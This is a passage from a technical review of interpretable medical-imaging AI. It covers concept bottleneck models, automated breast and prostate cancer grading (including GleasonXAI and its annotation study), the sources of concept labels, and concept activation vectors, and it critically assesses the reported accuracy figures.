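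Ma and Gilhuijs also assumed that someone already knows which findings are wrong. Koh and colleagues replaced findings whether or not they were wrong. Neither simulation involved a clinician deciding what to correct, and a tired clinician could overwrite a correct score as easily as fix a wrong one.

In some software that lists findings beside a grade, correcting a finding does not change the grade, though the screen can look the same as a bottleneck model's. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the findings and the grade side by side from the same internal layers. It graded about as well as the bottleneck models, with an error of 0.425, but changing a finding had no effect on the grade because the grade did not depend on it. A design in which $f$ receives both the findings and some direct information from the image can also look the same on screen. It is harder to recognise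 because a correction does change the grade, but the direct information may still carry traces of the finding that the radiologist removed.

Correcting a finding also shows how the model uses it, but not necessarily how the finding affects the disease. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in the knee may predict the arthritis grade well, so entering the right value for it improves the prediction, but reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

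Innani and colleagues use "contestability" to mean a clinician's ability to inspect, challenge and override an output, for example by changing a suggested Gleason grade, noting the disagreement and triggering a review. With a concept bottleneck, the pathologist can note that they rejected the finding of cribriform glands and accepted all the others, which gives the hospital a useful record of the correction.

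### How the form of the grade shapes the model

The Kellgren-Lawrence scale leaves radiologists some freedom in weighing the signs, so $f$ had to be learned from examples. Many other grading systems have written rules, so a developer can program $f$ directly and train only the part of the model that recognises findings.

**Gleason grades** depend on how much of the tumour each pattern covers, so $g$ has to label areas of tissue with findings rather than give one value per finding for the whole biopsy. The program can then assign each area the pattern its finding implies, measure the areas and apply the scoring rule. Most prostate models leave out the findings and label areas with patterns. *A generalised vision transformer-based self-supervised model for diagnosing and grading prostate cancer* describes one from March 2025 that combines patterns into Grade Groups for whole slides and reached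 a kappa of 0.59 on the PANDA slides. Mittmann and colleagues' model, GleasonXAI, labels areas with findings.

**Nottingham grades** are a sum, so developers can train one model per component and add up the scores. Jaroensri, Wulczyn and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for histologic grading of breast cancer*, did this for all three components. Their system works in four steps:

1. One network finds the invasive cancer on the slide, leaving out healthy tissue and cancer that is still confined to the ducts.
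2. Three further networks examine small patches of that area. One detects mitoses, one scores nuclear pleomorphism from 1 to 3, and one scores tubule formation from 1 to 3.
3. A simple statistical model turns the patch results into one score per component for the slide. For nuclei and tubules, it starts from the average patch probabilities. For mitoses, it uses how densely they occur in the quieter and busier parts of the tumour.
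4. The program adds the three scores and converts the total to grade 1, 2 or 3.

The researchers tested the system on 685 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public multi-hospital collection they had not used in training. Three pathologists had scored each slide, and their majority vote was the reference. The table gives quadratically weighted kappa values.

| Component | Model and majority vote | Model and individual pathologists | Pathologists among themselves |
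|---|---|---|---|
| Mitotic count | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear pleomorphism | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Tubule formation | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The model agreed with individual pathologists slightly better than they agreed with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had learned from majority votes, which even out personal habits. The figures for its agreement with the majority vote are also somewhat high, since the researchers left out slides on which no two pathologists agreed. The low values for nuclear pleomorphism are probably the most useful part of the table, because a pathologist who sees the three scores separately can trust the pleomorphism score less. A single figure for the overall grade would not allow this.

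Jaroensri and colleagues also checked the grades against what happened to 829 patients. They used the c-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the worse score relapsed or progressed first. Chance would give 0.5. The c-index was 0.60 for the models' grades and 0.58 for the pathologists', with wide margins of error. Neither set of grades predicts much by itself in this group, partly because the median follow-up was only about two years.

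The system is less transparent for mitoses than its design suggests. A statistical model derives the score from densities across the tumour instead of applying the Nottingham cut-offs to a count, so a pathologist who rejects five of the marked cells cannot work out the new score by hand. *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* (Simmat, Guichard and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool closer to the manual procedure. The tool detects mitoses, finds the areas where they are most frequent and assigns the score under the Elston and Ellis system.

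An earlier study, *Concordance in breast cancer grading by artificial intelligence*, also scored the three components automatically. Six pathologists and the AI graded 137 cancers, and agreement on the overall grade was moderate (kappa 0.47).

Newer breast cancer models often predict the grade without scoring its components. *Predicting Nottingham grade in breast cancer digital pathology using a foundation model*, from April 2025, describes a model that predicts the grade from the embeddings of UNI, a large general-purpose pathology network. The review *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer* found that most bowel cancer grading studies also classify tiles directly by grade. None of the studies it covers reported how well the model agreed with pathologists.

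**Meningiomas**, tumours of the membranes around the brain, are graded under the World Health Organization's 2021 classification. A tumour is grade 2 if it has 4 to 19 mitoses in ten high-power fields or grows into the brain. It also reaches grade 2 if it shows any three of five findings: high cellularity, small cells with relatively large nuclei, prominent nucleoli, growth in sheets, and necrosis. Twenty or more mitoses in ten high-power fields make it grade 3.

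A model for this system needs a mitosis counter, a detector for each of the other findings, and a few lines of code for the rule. The research tool xPath takes this approach. Because the rule uses thresholds, a single error can change the grade. For example, a tumour with three mitoses, no brain invasion and two of the five findings is grade 1, but one falsely detected mitosis would move it to grade 2. The pathologist would then have only four marked cells to check for the error.

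Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, has a comparable rule. An eye has at least the severe form if it shows more than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, beaded veins in two quarters, or a certain kind of abnormal small vessel in one. A model can count and locate all of these, so an eye doctor could check its grade quarter by quarter.

### Where the concept labels come from

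To train $g$, developers need images with known findings. These findings can come from expert labels, automatic measurements or existing reports.

Expert labels are the most direct source and the most expensive. For a fully annotated slide, Jaroensri and colleagues had three pathologists each score the three components for the whole slide. Each pathologist also scored nuclei and tubules in three regions of one square millimetre each and marked every mitosis in them. Each slide therefore needed 27 scores plus the mitosis marks, whereas a model that predicts the grade directly needs one label per slide. A cell counted as a mitosis only if at least two pathologists had marked it.

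Better definitions can make expert labels more consistent. In *A Validation Study of an Expanded Description of Glandular (Acinar)/Tubule Formation* (2025), a fuller description of what counts as a tubule improved agreement among both breast pathologists and trainees. A developer who settles definitions before annotation starts may need fewer readers per slide.

Automatic measurement suits findings that are counts or sizes. Ma and Gilhuijs, for example, labelled a lung nodule "large" if its diameter was at least 10 millimetres. *OA-MAP* (2026), a study of knee osteoarthritis, treats the disease as having progressed structurally if the joint space has narrowed by at least 0.7 millimetres. Anyone with the images can repeat these measurements.

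Mitoses are harder to measure, because a program first has to learn from experts what a mitosis looks like. It can then label far more slides than the experts could. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning*, published in February 2026, trained a counter on annotated breast cancer slides and applied it to samples from 14,571 patients with seven types of cancer. Patients with more mitoses per square millimetre had worse outcomes in every type except colorectal cancer. The study suggests using the count in prostate cancer as well, although the Gleason system does not include it.

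Some of the things a program can measure are not findings. In *Explainable Hybrid Deep‐Radiomic Graph Learning Framework for Automated IDC Aggressiveness Grading*, Inamdar and Shaila (2026) combine deep features with statistics of texture, shape and brightness, and report how much individual statistics contributed to the grade. A pathologist who learns that a texture statistic raised the grade has no criterion to check the statistic against.

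Pathology reports already describe many findings in words, and a language model can turn them into labels. In a breast cancer example from *PathReasoner-R1* (2026), the program extracts phrases such as "marked nuclear pleomorphism" and "lack of tubule formation" from a report, links each to a component score of 3, and links the scores to Nottingham grade III. However, the program may have inferred another finding from the grade. The report mentions numerous mitoses, and "high mitotic rate" appears in the chain of reasons, but the list of extracted phrases includes the grade and not the mitoses. A model would learn nothing about the tissue from a label inferred this way.

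### Findings extracted from brain tumour reports

In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to extract findings from the reports for a whole dataset of 199 slides of brain tumours from children and young adults. GPT-4 placed five findings from each report on ordered scales. The researchers' own model sorts the tumours into four classes: ependymoma, other low-grade tumours, other high-grade tumours, and tumours that don't arise from the brain's supporting cells, so the task is part grading and part diagnosis.

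| Finding | Scale |
|---|---|
| Cellularity (how densely the cells are packed) | absent, low, mild to moderate, high |
| Pleomorphism | absent, mild, marked |
| Mitotic activity | absent, rare, present but not increased, increased, high |
| Necrosis | absent, focal, definite, pseudopalisading (ringed by crowded tumour cells) |
| Rosenthal fibres (protein clumps typical of one slow-growing tumour) | absent, focal, abundant |

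Reports often leave findings out. If a report states that there is no necrosis, GPT-4 records "absent", and the model learns from that label. If the report does not mention necrosis, GPT-4 records "not mentioned", and the training program drops necrosis from the concept loss for that slide and averages the loss over the remaining findings. This is safer than treating unmentioned findings as absent, but it doesn't remove all bias. Pathologists probably mention Rosenthal fibres more often when they see them, so the model would learn from too few slides without the fibres.

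The researchers checked GPT-4's labels against a pathologist's reading for only 20 randomly chosen reports. They report agreement of over 85% for cellularity, necrosis and vascular proliferation, and 70% to 75% for pleomorphism and mitotic activity. Vascular proliferation is not one of the five findings, and they report no figure for Rosenthal fibres. Roughly one in four of the pleomorphism and mitotic activity labels that the image model learns from is therefore open to dispute.

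The image model uses two views of each slide, the tiles and a graph of how neighbouring cells are arranged. Wang and colleagues compared it with four models without concepts, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. PathMoE scored highest at 0.799, followed by the concept model at 0.773, and the other three scored between 0.652 and 0.729. All four comparison models had the advantage of also using the text of the pathology report. When trained on only 50 slides, a version of the concept model that also predicts laboratory markers scored 0.667, compared with 0.564 for PathMoE. Each test set contained only about 20 slides, so a few cases could change the ranking.

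These results don't come from a strict bottleneck. Koh and colleagues passed a single number per finding to the second stage. Wang and colleagues pass 16. The model computes one set of 16 numbers for a high level of the finding, $c^+$, and another for a low level, $c^-$, and mixes them according to the probability $p$ that the finding is present:

$$\hat c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^- + r$$

The last term, $r$, comes straight from the model's general embedding of the slide and bypasses the probability. A pathologist can read $p$, but the class also depends on $r$ and on any other information in the 16 numbers. This extra information is called leakage.

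In one case, the pathology report recorded six mitoses in ten high-power fields, but the model gave high mitotic activity a probability of 0.02. It still correctly classified the tumour as high-grade, and the other five of its six most influential concepts matched an independent neuropathologist's reasoning. Raising $p$ to 1 would correct the visible error but leave $r$ unchanged. Wang and colleagues did not test the effects of such corrections.

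The model also contains four sub-networks, each with its own values for the same findings. The one that works mainly from the cell graph has the most influence on the result, but it predicts few of the findings well. For cellularity and mitotic activity, it does about as well as chance or worse. Much of the decision therefore comes from a sub-network whose values for the named findings are mostly unreliable.

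### Does accuracy fall?

When Wang and colleagues restricted their model to single probabilities, macro-F1 fell from 0.749 to 0.415 for a version based on laboratory markers, and from 0.747 to 0.368 for one that combined markers with the five findings. In the knee study, using single numbers had not reduced accuracy.

Two differences probably explain this. Radiologists use the ten knee findings directly to assign the grade, so the list contains most of the information $f$ needs. The brain tumour list is less complete. The neuropathologist who reviewed an ependymoma case said the model's six main concepts would not justify the diagnosis by themselves, because experts rely largely on growth pattern and overall morphology. The knee study also had more than 36,000 images for training, while the brain tumour study had 199 slides.

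Koh and colleagues lost less accuracy when they trained models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of photographs, while the independent and sequential bottlenecks misidentified about 24%. Joint training lowered the error to 19.9%, but with $\lambda=0.01$, a weight that leaves the concept values less closely tied to the attributes they are named after.

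For diseases with good grading criteria, the evidence on accuracy is fairly reassuring. In breast cancer, even a model that doesn't have to follow the components of the Nottingham grade has not clearly done better than the grade. *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification* compared one such model, Stratipath, with pathologists' Nottingham grades in 2,466 patients. The c-index for distant recurrence was 0.71 for the model and 0.72 for the grade.

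The cost in labels is the bigger obstacle, though a bottleneck can partly repay it. On the knees, a sequentially trained model needed only about a quarter of the images to match an ordinary network trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues worked out when to expect such a saving, in a simplified case where all relationships are linear and the training set is very large. If the image has $d$ dimensions and the model uses $k$ concepts, then

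$$\frac{\text{excess error with bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}}\le\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

Here $r$ is the noise in the findings divided by the noise in the grades, with both measured as variances. With ten concepts and 1,000 dimensions, the bottleneck has at most 10% of the excess error if the findings are a tenth as noisy as the grades, and at most 80% if they are four times as noisy. Gleason grading may be closer to the second case, since pathologists in the dataset of Mittmann and colleagues often agreed less on findings than on patterns.

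Ma and Gilhuijs tried to manage with fewer labels by giving the model general knowledge about the findings. If 60% of malignant breast masses are known to have spiky margins, the model's predictions for unlabelled malignant masses should average 0.6, and training penalises it if they don't. The same kind of knowledge sets the starting weights of $f$. Suppose 80% of masses with spiky margins are malignant, and 30% of those without. The starting weight is the difference in log odds:

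$$w=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 2.2$$

When 10% of patients had finding labels, this raised the average AUC for recognising findings in breast masses from 0.619 to 0.741. Most of the gain came from the starting weights. The researchers used more labels than the 10% figure implies, because they calculated the percentages from the findings of the whole training group. When they instead used rough percentages from general radiology knowledge, much of the benefit remained. Averaged over settings with labels for 0% to 20% of patients, the AUC for findings in masses was 0.585 without prior knowledge, 0.681 with the rough percentages and 0.716 with the calculated ones.

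Ma and Gilhuijs tried to do without labels for the findings by using two vision-language models, which match images to text descriptions. Both models recognised the findings at about chance level.

The standard bottleneck, without the added knowledge, shows why such models shouldn't be judged by accuracy alone. In the same low-label settings, it separated malignant from benign breast masses with an AUC of 0.819, almost as well as the improved version, but it recognised the findings barely better than chance. A clinician using it would have received largely meaningless reasons for mostly correct diagnoses.

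## How does GleasonXAI explain Gleason patterns, and how well?

In October 2025, a team led by the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) in Heidelberg published GleasonXAI, a model that grades prostate cancer. It assigns a finding to each pixel of a tissue image and works out the Gleason pattern from those findings, so it is a type of concept bottleneck model. Mittmann and colleagues trained it on images in which pathologists had outlined the features that justified each pattern, and they released these annotations publicly.

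### A vocabulary on three levels

The researchers started from a description of Gleason grading on the reference website PathologyOutlines. With a specialist in urological pathology they split it into short, separate statements, and a panel of nine specialists had them adapt the wording to current terminology. The top level of the resulting vocabulary contains the Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. Below them are nine "explanations", which are findings in the ordinary clinical sense:

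- **Pattern 3:** individual glands; compressed or angular glands
- **Pattern 4:** poorly formed glands (including fused ones); cribriform glands; glomeruloid glands
- **Pattern 5:** solid groups of tumour cells; cords; single cells; comedonecrosis

The lowest level has 32 "sub-explanations", such as "slit-like lumina" under pattern 4. Annotators used these descriptions, and the researchers then grouped their answers into the nine findings.

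Each description was supposed to be specific to one pattern, but some are hard to tell apart. In the supplement to Mittmann and colleagues' preprint, the pattern 3 list includes glands very close together with little connective tissue between them, and the pattern 4 list includes glands very close together with little or no connective tissue. A pathologist who picks one of these has in effect already decided on the pattern, so the description does little to justify the grade.

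### How the pathologists annotated the cores

The researchers collected 1,567 images of tissue microarray cores from a commercial supplier, a public research dataset and a 2019 grading competition. They dropped images without suitable cancer, with quality problems, or finished by fewer than three pathologists, which left 1,015.

Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries took part, with a median of 15 years' experience. One helped write the vocabulary, six outlined Gleason patterns in images that lacked such outlines, and 47 annotated findings. The final dataset includes annotations from 42 of those 47, with three annotators per image. The researchers generally grouped anyone with five years' experience or less with two colleagues who had at least 15.

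Each annotator saw a core with an area already outlined and assigned to a Gleason pattern, and had to mark the features that explained that pattern. If they disagreed with it, they could choose a finding from another pattern or write their own. The annotators mostly kept to the given pattern, and most exceptions were at the boundaries between patterns 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5.

This procedure affects what the labels mean. A pathologist who has to explain why an area is pattern 4 will look for pattern 4 findings, and might have described the same glands differently without the prompt. The finding labels therefore contain some information about the grade, which makes it less surprising that a model trained on them can also recognise the patterns.

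### How far the annotators agreed

Mittmann and colleagues compared the three annotators' labels pixel by pixel, leaving out the blank glass around the tissue. A pixel has a unique majority label if at least two of the three annotators gave it the same label.

| Level | Unique majority label | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 97.54% | 61.30% |
| Findings | 86.41% | 45.35% |
| Sub-explanations | 67.76% | 29.96% |

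Unmarked tissue counts as benign, so two annotators who both left a pixel unmarked are counted as agreeing on it. The shared outlines probably raised the agreement figures further. But some of the disagreement is only about where a gland ends. Where all three annotators differed about the finding, one of them had left the pixel unmarked in 65% of cases, and the other two had mostly chosen different findings from the same pattern.

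The researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa for whether a finding was present anywhere in an image. These are the values over all images, from the preprint's supplement:

| Finding | Pattern | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Individual glands | 3 | 0.71 |
| Compressed or angular glands | 3 | 0.15 |
| Poorly formed glands | 4 | 0.53 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 0.43 |
| Glomeruloid glands | 4 | 0.33 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 5 | 0.55 |
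| Cords | 5 | 0.53 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.35 |
| Single cells | 5 | 0.18 |

Kappa was 0.78 for Gleason pattern 3, 0.68 for pattern 4 and 0.79 for pattern 5. The article's main text swaps the values for single cells and compressed glands.

Annotators agreed even less on the location of rare findings. For comedonecrosis, single cells, glomeruloid glands and compressed glands, between 88% and 95% of the marked pixels were marked by only one annotator. Agreement on most of the sub-explanations was poor even at the level of the whole image, with a kappa of 0.08 for slit-like lumina, for example.

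The researchers therefore trained the final model on the nine findings. When they tried the 32 sub-explanations with the same method, the model became much worse at recognising the patterns. They reversed most of this decline by also rewarding the model for getting the pattern right. But this reward goes to every finding that belongs to the correct pattern, including wrong ones, and the model then identified the findings less accurately. Training a model for the grade and the reasons together can thus improve the grade while making the reasons less accurate.

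### How the model labels a pixel

GleasonXAI is a U-Net, a type of network for dividing an image into labelled areas. Its first half shrinks the image step by step, so that each remaining value summarises a larger piece of tissue. The second half enlarges the result back to the original size. At each size, a direct connection carries fine detail from the first half to the second, because shrinking would otherwise blur the edges of the glands. For every pixel, the network returns a probability for each of the nine findings and for benign tissue, and these ten probabilities add up to 1.

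The software then adds up the probabilities of the findings that belong to the same pattern. Suppose that the network gives one pixel these values:

| Class | Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual glands | 3 | 0.40 |
| Poorly formed glands | 4 | 0.35 |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 0.20 |
| Benign tissue | none | 0.05 |

The most likely finding is individual glands, a feature of pattern 3. But the probabilities of the two pattern 4 findings add up to 0.55, so the model assigns pattern 4.

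Both results follow correctly from the same numbers, but together they could confuse a pathologist. The example maps in the article colour each pixel by its most likely finding. Software that displayed such a map beside the summed pattern would show "individual glands" as the reason for pattern 4, which contradicts the grading criteria. A developer could avoid this by showing the most likely finding within the chosen pattern, which here is poorly formed glands.

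The sum is also easy to correct by hand. If a pathologist rules out cribriform glands, the software can set that value to 0 and rescale the others to add up to 1. The value for individual glands then rises to 0.50 and the value for poorly formed glands to 0.44, which changes the pixel to pattern 3. Mittmann and colleagues did not test such corrections.

### Soft labels

Most developers who have several annotators per image train on the majority vote. If two pathologists mark a pixel as poorly formed glands and one marks it as cribriform, the label is "poorly formed glands". If all three disagree, there is no majority and the pixel is left out of training, which would have excluded 13.59% of the tissue pixels at the level of findings.

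A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each option. The first pixel gets 0.67 for poorly formed glands and 0.33 for cribriform glands, and a pixel on which all three annotators disagree gets 0.33 for each of their choices. Soft labels therefore keep every pixel and every minority opinion in the training set.

Training on soft labels needs a suitable measure of error. Researchers usually score labelled areas with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of their sizes. If a pathologist marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80 and they share 60, the Dice score is $2\times60/(100+80)=0.67$. This version assumes that each pixel is either inside an area or outside it. Mittmann and colleagues adapted it to probabilities and called the result SoftDiceLoss. Without a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

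$$L=1-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}D_c,\qquad D_c=\frac{2\sum_i p_{ic}\,y_{ic}}{\sum_i (p_{ic}+y_{ic})}$$

Here $p_{ic}$ is the model's probability for class $c$ at pixel $i$, $y_{ic}$ is the share of annotators who chose that class, and $C$ is the number of classes. Because the formula averages over classes, a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

The loss can favour a model that departs from the annotators' split over one that reproduces it. Suppose that all three annotators marked one pixel as cribriform and only one marked a second pixel. A model that matches them perfectly, with probabilities of 1 and 0.33, gets $D_c=0.83$, but one with probabilities of 1 and 0 gets 0.86. Raising $p_{ic}$ improves $D_c$ only where $y_{ic}$ is greater than $D_c/2$. Training therefore tends to lower the probabilities of pixels that only one annotator marked if the model recognises the class well, but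 to raise them if the class has a $D_c$ of 0.2. This fits the study's result that GleasonXAI gave rare findings more probability than the annotators had.

### What the model got right

The researchers trained on 70% of the cores, used 15% to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 15%, or about 150 cores. They trained each version three times and averaged the results. All scores in the table below are for Gleason patterns. The plain Dice score pools all pixels, so it equals the share of pixels labelled correctly. Macro Dice averages the separate scores for each class.

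| Trained on | Labels | Loss | Dice | Macro Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | soft | SoftDiceLoss (GleasonXAI) | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| Findings | soft | cross-entropy | 0.632 | 0.625 |
| Findings | majority | Dice loss | 0.643 | 0.610 |
| Findings | majority | cross-entropy | 0.369 | 0.168 |
| Patterns | soft | SoftDiceLoss | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Patterns | soft | cross-entropy | 0.736 | 0.733 |

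GleasonXAI scored 0.713, against 0.691 for a model trained directly on patterns with the same loss. Mittmann and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce accuracy. However, the best directly trained model reached 0.736 using cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises low probabilities for the right class. GleasonXAI scored about two percentage points below that model, a small loss in exchange for named findings. The researchers also chose SoftDiceLoss after comparing the versions on the test cores, so GleasonXAI's scores may be slightly too high.

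As evidence for soft labels, the article highlights that they reached a Macro Dice of 0.625 with cross-entropy, while majority labels reached 0.168 with the same loss. This gap is weak evidence about majority labels in general, because they reached 0.610 with the ordinary Dice loss. A score of 0.168 is close to total failure, since a map that gave every pixel the same label would score about 0.13 if that label were right for 36% of pixels. Two other models in the supplement got exactly these values.

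Before the researchers summed the findings into patterns, the two cross-entropy models were much closer, at 0.348 and 0.314. Most of the gap therefore appears only after summing, perhaps because many small probabilities for one pattern added up to more than a larger one for the correct class, as in the pixel above. Soft labels still did better when the researchers trained on findings, but usually by a modest margin.

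GleasonXAI was less accurate on the findings than on the patterns. Its Dice score for findings was 0.643, meaning it correctly labelled about 64% of pixels, either with the right finding or as benign tissue. The Macro Dice was only 0.367, because the model did badly on rare findings. Both figures exclude pixels on which all three annotators disagreed, which are likely to be among the hardest.

Among the classes that the model did predict, accuracy ranged from 44.4% for poorly formed glands to 73.8% for individual glands. The low accuracy for poorly formed glands matters because this is the label a pathologist would most want to check. It was the most widely annotated finding, marked by at least one annotator in 729 of the 1,015 images, and it is the form of pattern 4 that pathologists most easily confuse with pattern 3. The model mostly confused neighbouring patterns, or tumour with benign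 tissue, and rarely confused pattern 3 with pattern 5.

The model's probabilities also don't reliably predict how a pathologist's colleagues would label an image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the probabilities and the annotators' split was 0.32 for patterns and 0.43 for findings. Some gap is unavoidable because three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Still, the gap is too large for a displayed "35% cribriform" to mean that about a third of pathologists would call the glands cribriform.

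In some images the model drew finer outlines than the annotators and marked small structures that few or none of them had marked. Mittmann and colleagues see this as confirmation of the model's quality. They may be right, but nobody checked whether those structures were there.

### Why comedonecrosis never came first

GleasonXAI never ranked comedonecrosis as the most likely finding at any pixel where a majority of annotators had chosen it. The same was true of the other rarest findings, including glomeruloid glands and single cells, although the model did give them all some probability.

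For comedonecrosis, the cause is largely the labels. The finding was rare, and usually only one of the three annotators marked a given pixel as comedonecrosis, so its soft label was mostly 0.33. In 55% of the pixels marked as comedonecrosis, at least one annotator had also chosen solid groups of tumour cells. A model that learns from such labels will tend to rank solid groups above comedonecrosis. The model's coarse resolution may have made this worse by blurring the fragments of dead nuclei that help to identify necrosis.

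The error often leaves the grade unchanged, because solid groups also belong to pattern 5 and the sum still gives pattern 5. Mittmann and colleagues report that the model's overall sensitivity for that pattern was high. But the explanation then omits comedonecrosis, which studies have linked to worse outcomes after surgery and which pathologists are expected to look for when they assess risk.

The grade itself can be wrong if the dead cells lie inside a cribriform gland. Necrosis makes such a gland pattern 5, but the model will assign pattern 4 if it detects only the cribriform structure. Missing even a few single cells can also make a biopsy's grade too low. A display limited to the most likely finding would not alert the pathologist to possible necrosis or single cells in these cases. Mittmann and colleagues suggest showing every finding whose probability exceeds a threshold, so that less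 likely findings can also appear on the map.

### From cores to biopsies

All of these results come from small discs of tissue, called cores. The researchers randomly split cores from the same three collections into training and test sets, so the model had already trained on other images from the same sources, with annotations from the same groups of people. The test doesn't show how well the model would perform on images from a new laboratory.

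Mittmann and colleagues also ran GleasonXAI on whole slides with annotated patterns. They call the first results promising but say the model needs refinement, especially in its precision for pattern 5, because too much of what it labels as pattern 5 is something else. This is a serious weakness on a biopsy because even a few false areas of pattern 5 can raise the Grade Group.

No pathologist used the tool in the study. The article cites evidence that explanations of this kind increase trust and shorten reading time, but the evidence comes from two other models, one for melanoma and one for prostate MRI scans. DKFZ's press release for the study, *Transparent artificial intelligence improves assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness*, says GleasonXAI should increase acceptance in the clinic and can help young pathologists learn typical patterns. The study did not test either effect, though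 both are reasonable to hope for.

As of early December 2026, no reader study or external validation of GleasonXAI seems to have appeared. The closest work is *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026), which uses the GleasonXAI dataset's annotations to name features inside a different model. The paper tests that model on cores labelled by groups of annotators whose labels it had not learned from, a stricter test than a random split.

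Even so, they could use only six of the nine findings. Compressed glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells had too little tissue that at least two annotators had marked. For the rest, they report the AUC for telling spots with the finding from spots without it:

| Finding | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cords | 0.949 |
| Solid groups of tumour cells | 0.943 |
| Well-formed individual glands | 0.921 |
| Cribriform glands | 0.899 |
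| Poorly formed and fused glands | 0.759 |
| Comedonecrosis | 0.719 |

Poorly formed glands and comedonecrosis were difficult for this model too, which suggests that the problem is in the labels or the findings and not just in GleasonXAI's design. Disagreement between annotators can't fully explain the difficulty, since annotators agreed about equally well on cords and on poorly formed glands. The broad definition of poorly formed glands may contribute, because the model has to learn several different appearances under one name. The result for comedonecrosis was also unstable, rising as high as 0.860 when the researchers repeated the training.

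The annotations carry over to real biopsies to some extent. Zafeiriou and colleagues detected cribriform glands with an AUC of 0.849 on images from a hospital that contributed no training data. The AUC was 0.789 for distinguishing cribriform glands from other kinds of pattern 4, which is harder and more useful. The test images came from just 21 patients, and the margins of error are wide.

Researchers have tested models for single findings more thoroughly. *Finding Holes* describes a detector for cribriform glands, a finding that the study treats as a reason against active surveillance. Its developers trained it on 640 biopsies and validated it on 266 slides from three outside cohorts, whose laboratories and scanners were new to the model. They also compared it with nine specialists on 88 slides from their internal test set. GleasonXAI would need similar tests for each of its nine findings,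 and collecting enough slides would be hardest for the rare ones it misses.

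## Can findings be read out of a model that was not built to name them?

GleasonXAI learned its findings from outlines dozens of pathologists drew by hand. Most grading models have learned from grades alone, and a hospital that already uses one may want explanations of the model's grades without replacing it. Post hoc methods look for findings in the model's embedding, the numbers it already computes from an image. They can succeed only if the embedding contains information about the finding, and their results explain the grade only if the model uses that information.

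### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to test a trained model for any concept that a user can illustrate with examples. For cribriform glands, it would work like this:

1. A developer collects images with cribriform glands and random images without them. For everyday objects, 30 pictures of a concept were sometimes enough.
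2. The developer runs both sets through the grading model and stores the embeddings from one of its layers.
3. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector $v$ is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the cribriform side.
4. For a new image $x$, the software calculates how the score for pattern 4 would change if the embedding moved slightly along the arrow.

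If $f(x)$ is the embedding and $h$ is the part of the model that turns it into a score for pattern 4, the result of the last step is

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the score rises by 1.5 per unit of the first number and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second, then $S=0.6\times1.5-0.8\times0.5=0.5$. Moving the embedding by 0.1 along $v$ would raise the score by about 0.05.

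The method's summary figure, the TCAV score, is the share of images in a class for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100 pattern 4 images, the score is 0.8. Even a random set of images produces some arrow, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images. They discard a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the TCAV score was high for findings that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that points to a higher grade. The model often graded mild disease as moderate, and this score offered a plausible explanation for the error. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give that finding less weight, but concept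 activation vectors only measure a finding's influence on the grade.

The method can mislead a clinician with one biopsy, because $S$ measures what would happen if the image became more cribriform, whether or not it contains any cribriform glands. A patch of pure pattern 3 can have a high $S$, so software that listed "cribriform glands" as a reason whenever $S$ was positive would name findings that aren't there.

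The arrow can also reflect anything else the example images have in common. If the first number in the embedding above records stain darkness, the second records gland shape, and the cribriform examples came from a laboratory with a dark stain, the arrow (0.6, 0.8) points partly towards darkness. If the grading model uses only darkness, with a slope of 1, $S$ is 0.6, and the model appears sensitive to cribriform glands even though they don't affect its grade. Taking the comparison images from the same slides would reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues also train arrows between two related concepts, which for pattern 4 could be cribriform and poorly formed glands.

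### Findings that come as measurements

Nuclear size varies continuously, so sorting images into "large nuclei" and "no large nuclei" loses information. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the separator with a regression that finds the vector $v$ for which $v\cdot f(x)$ best predicts a measurement, such as the average area of the nuclei in the image. The sensitivity calculation stays the same.

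Their model sorted patches of lymph node into tissue with and without breast cancer, with 92% accuracy. To choose the measurements, they started from nuclear pleomorphism in the Nottingham system and computed six statistics of size, shape and texture from breast tissue in which the outlines of the nuclei were already known. Their relevance score combines how well the regression fits ($R^2$) with the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the sensitivities:

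$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

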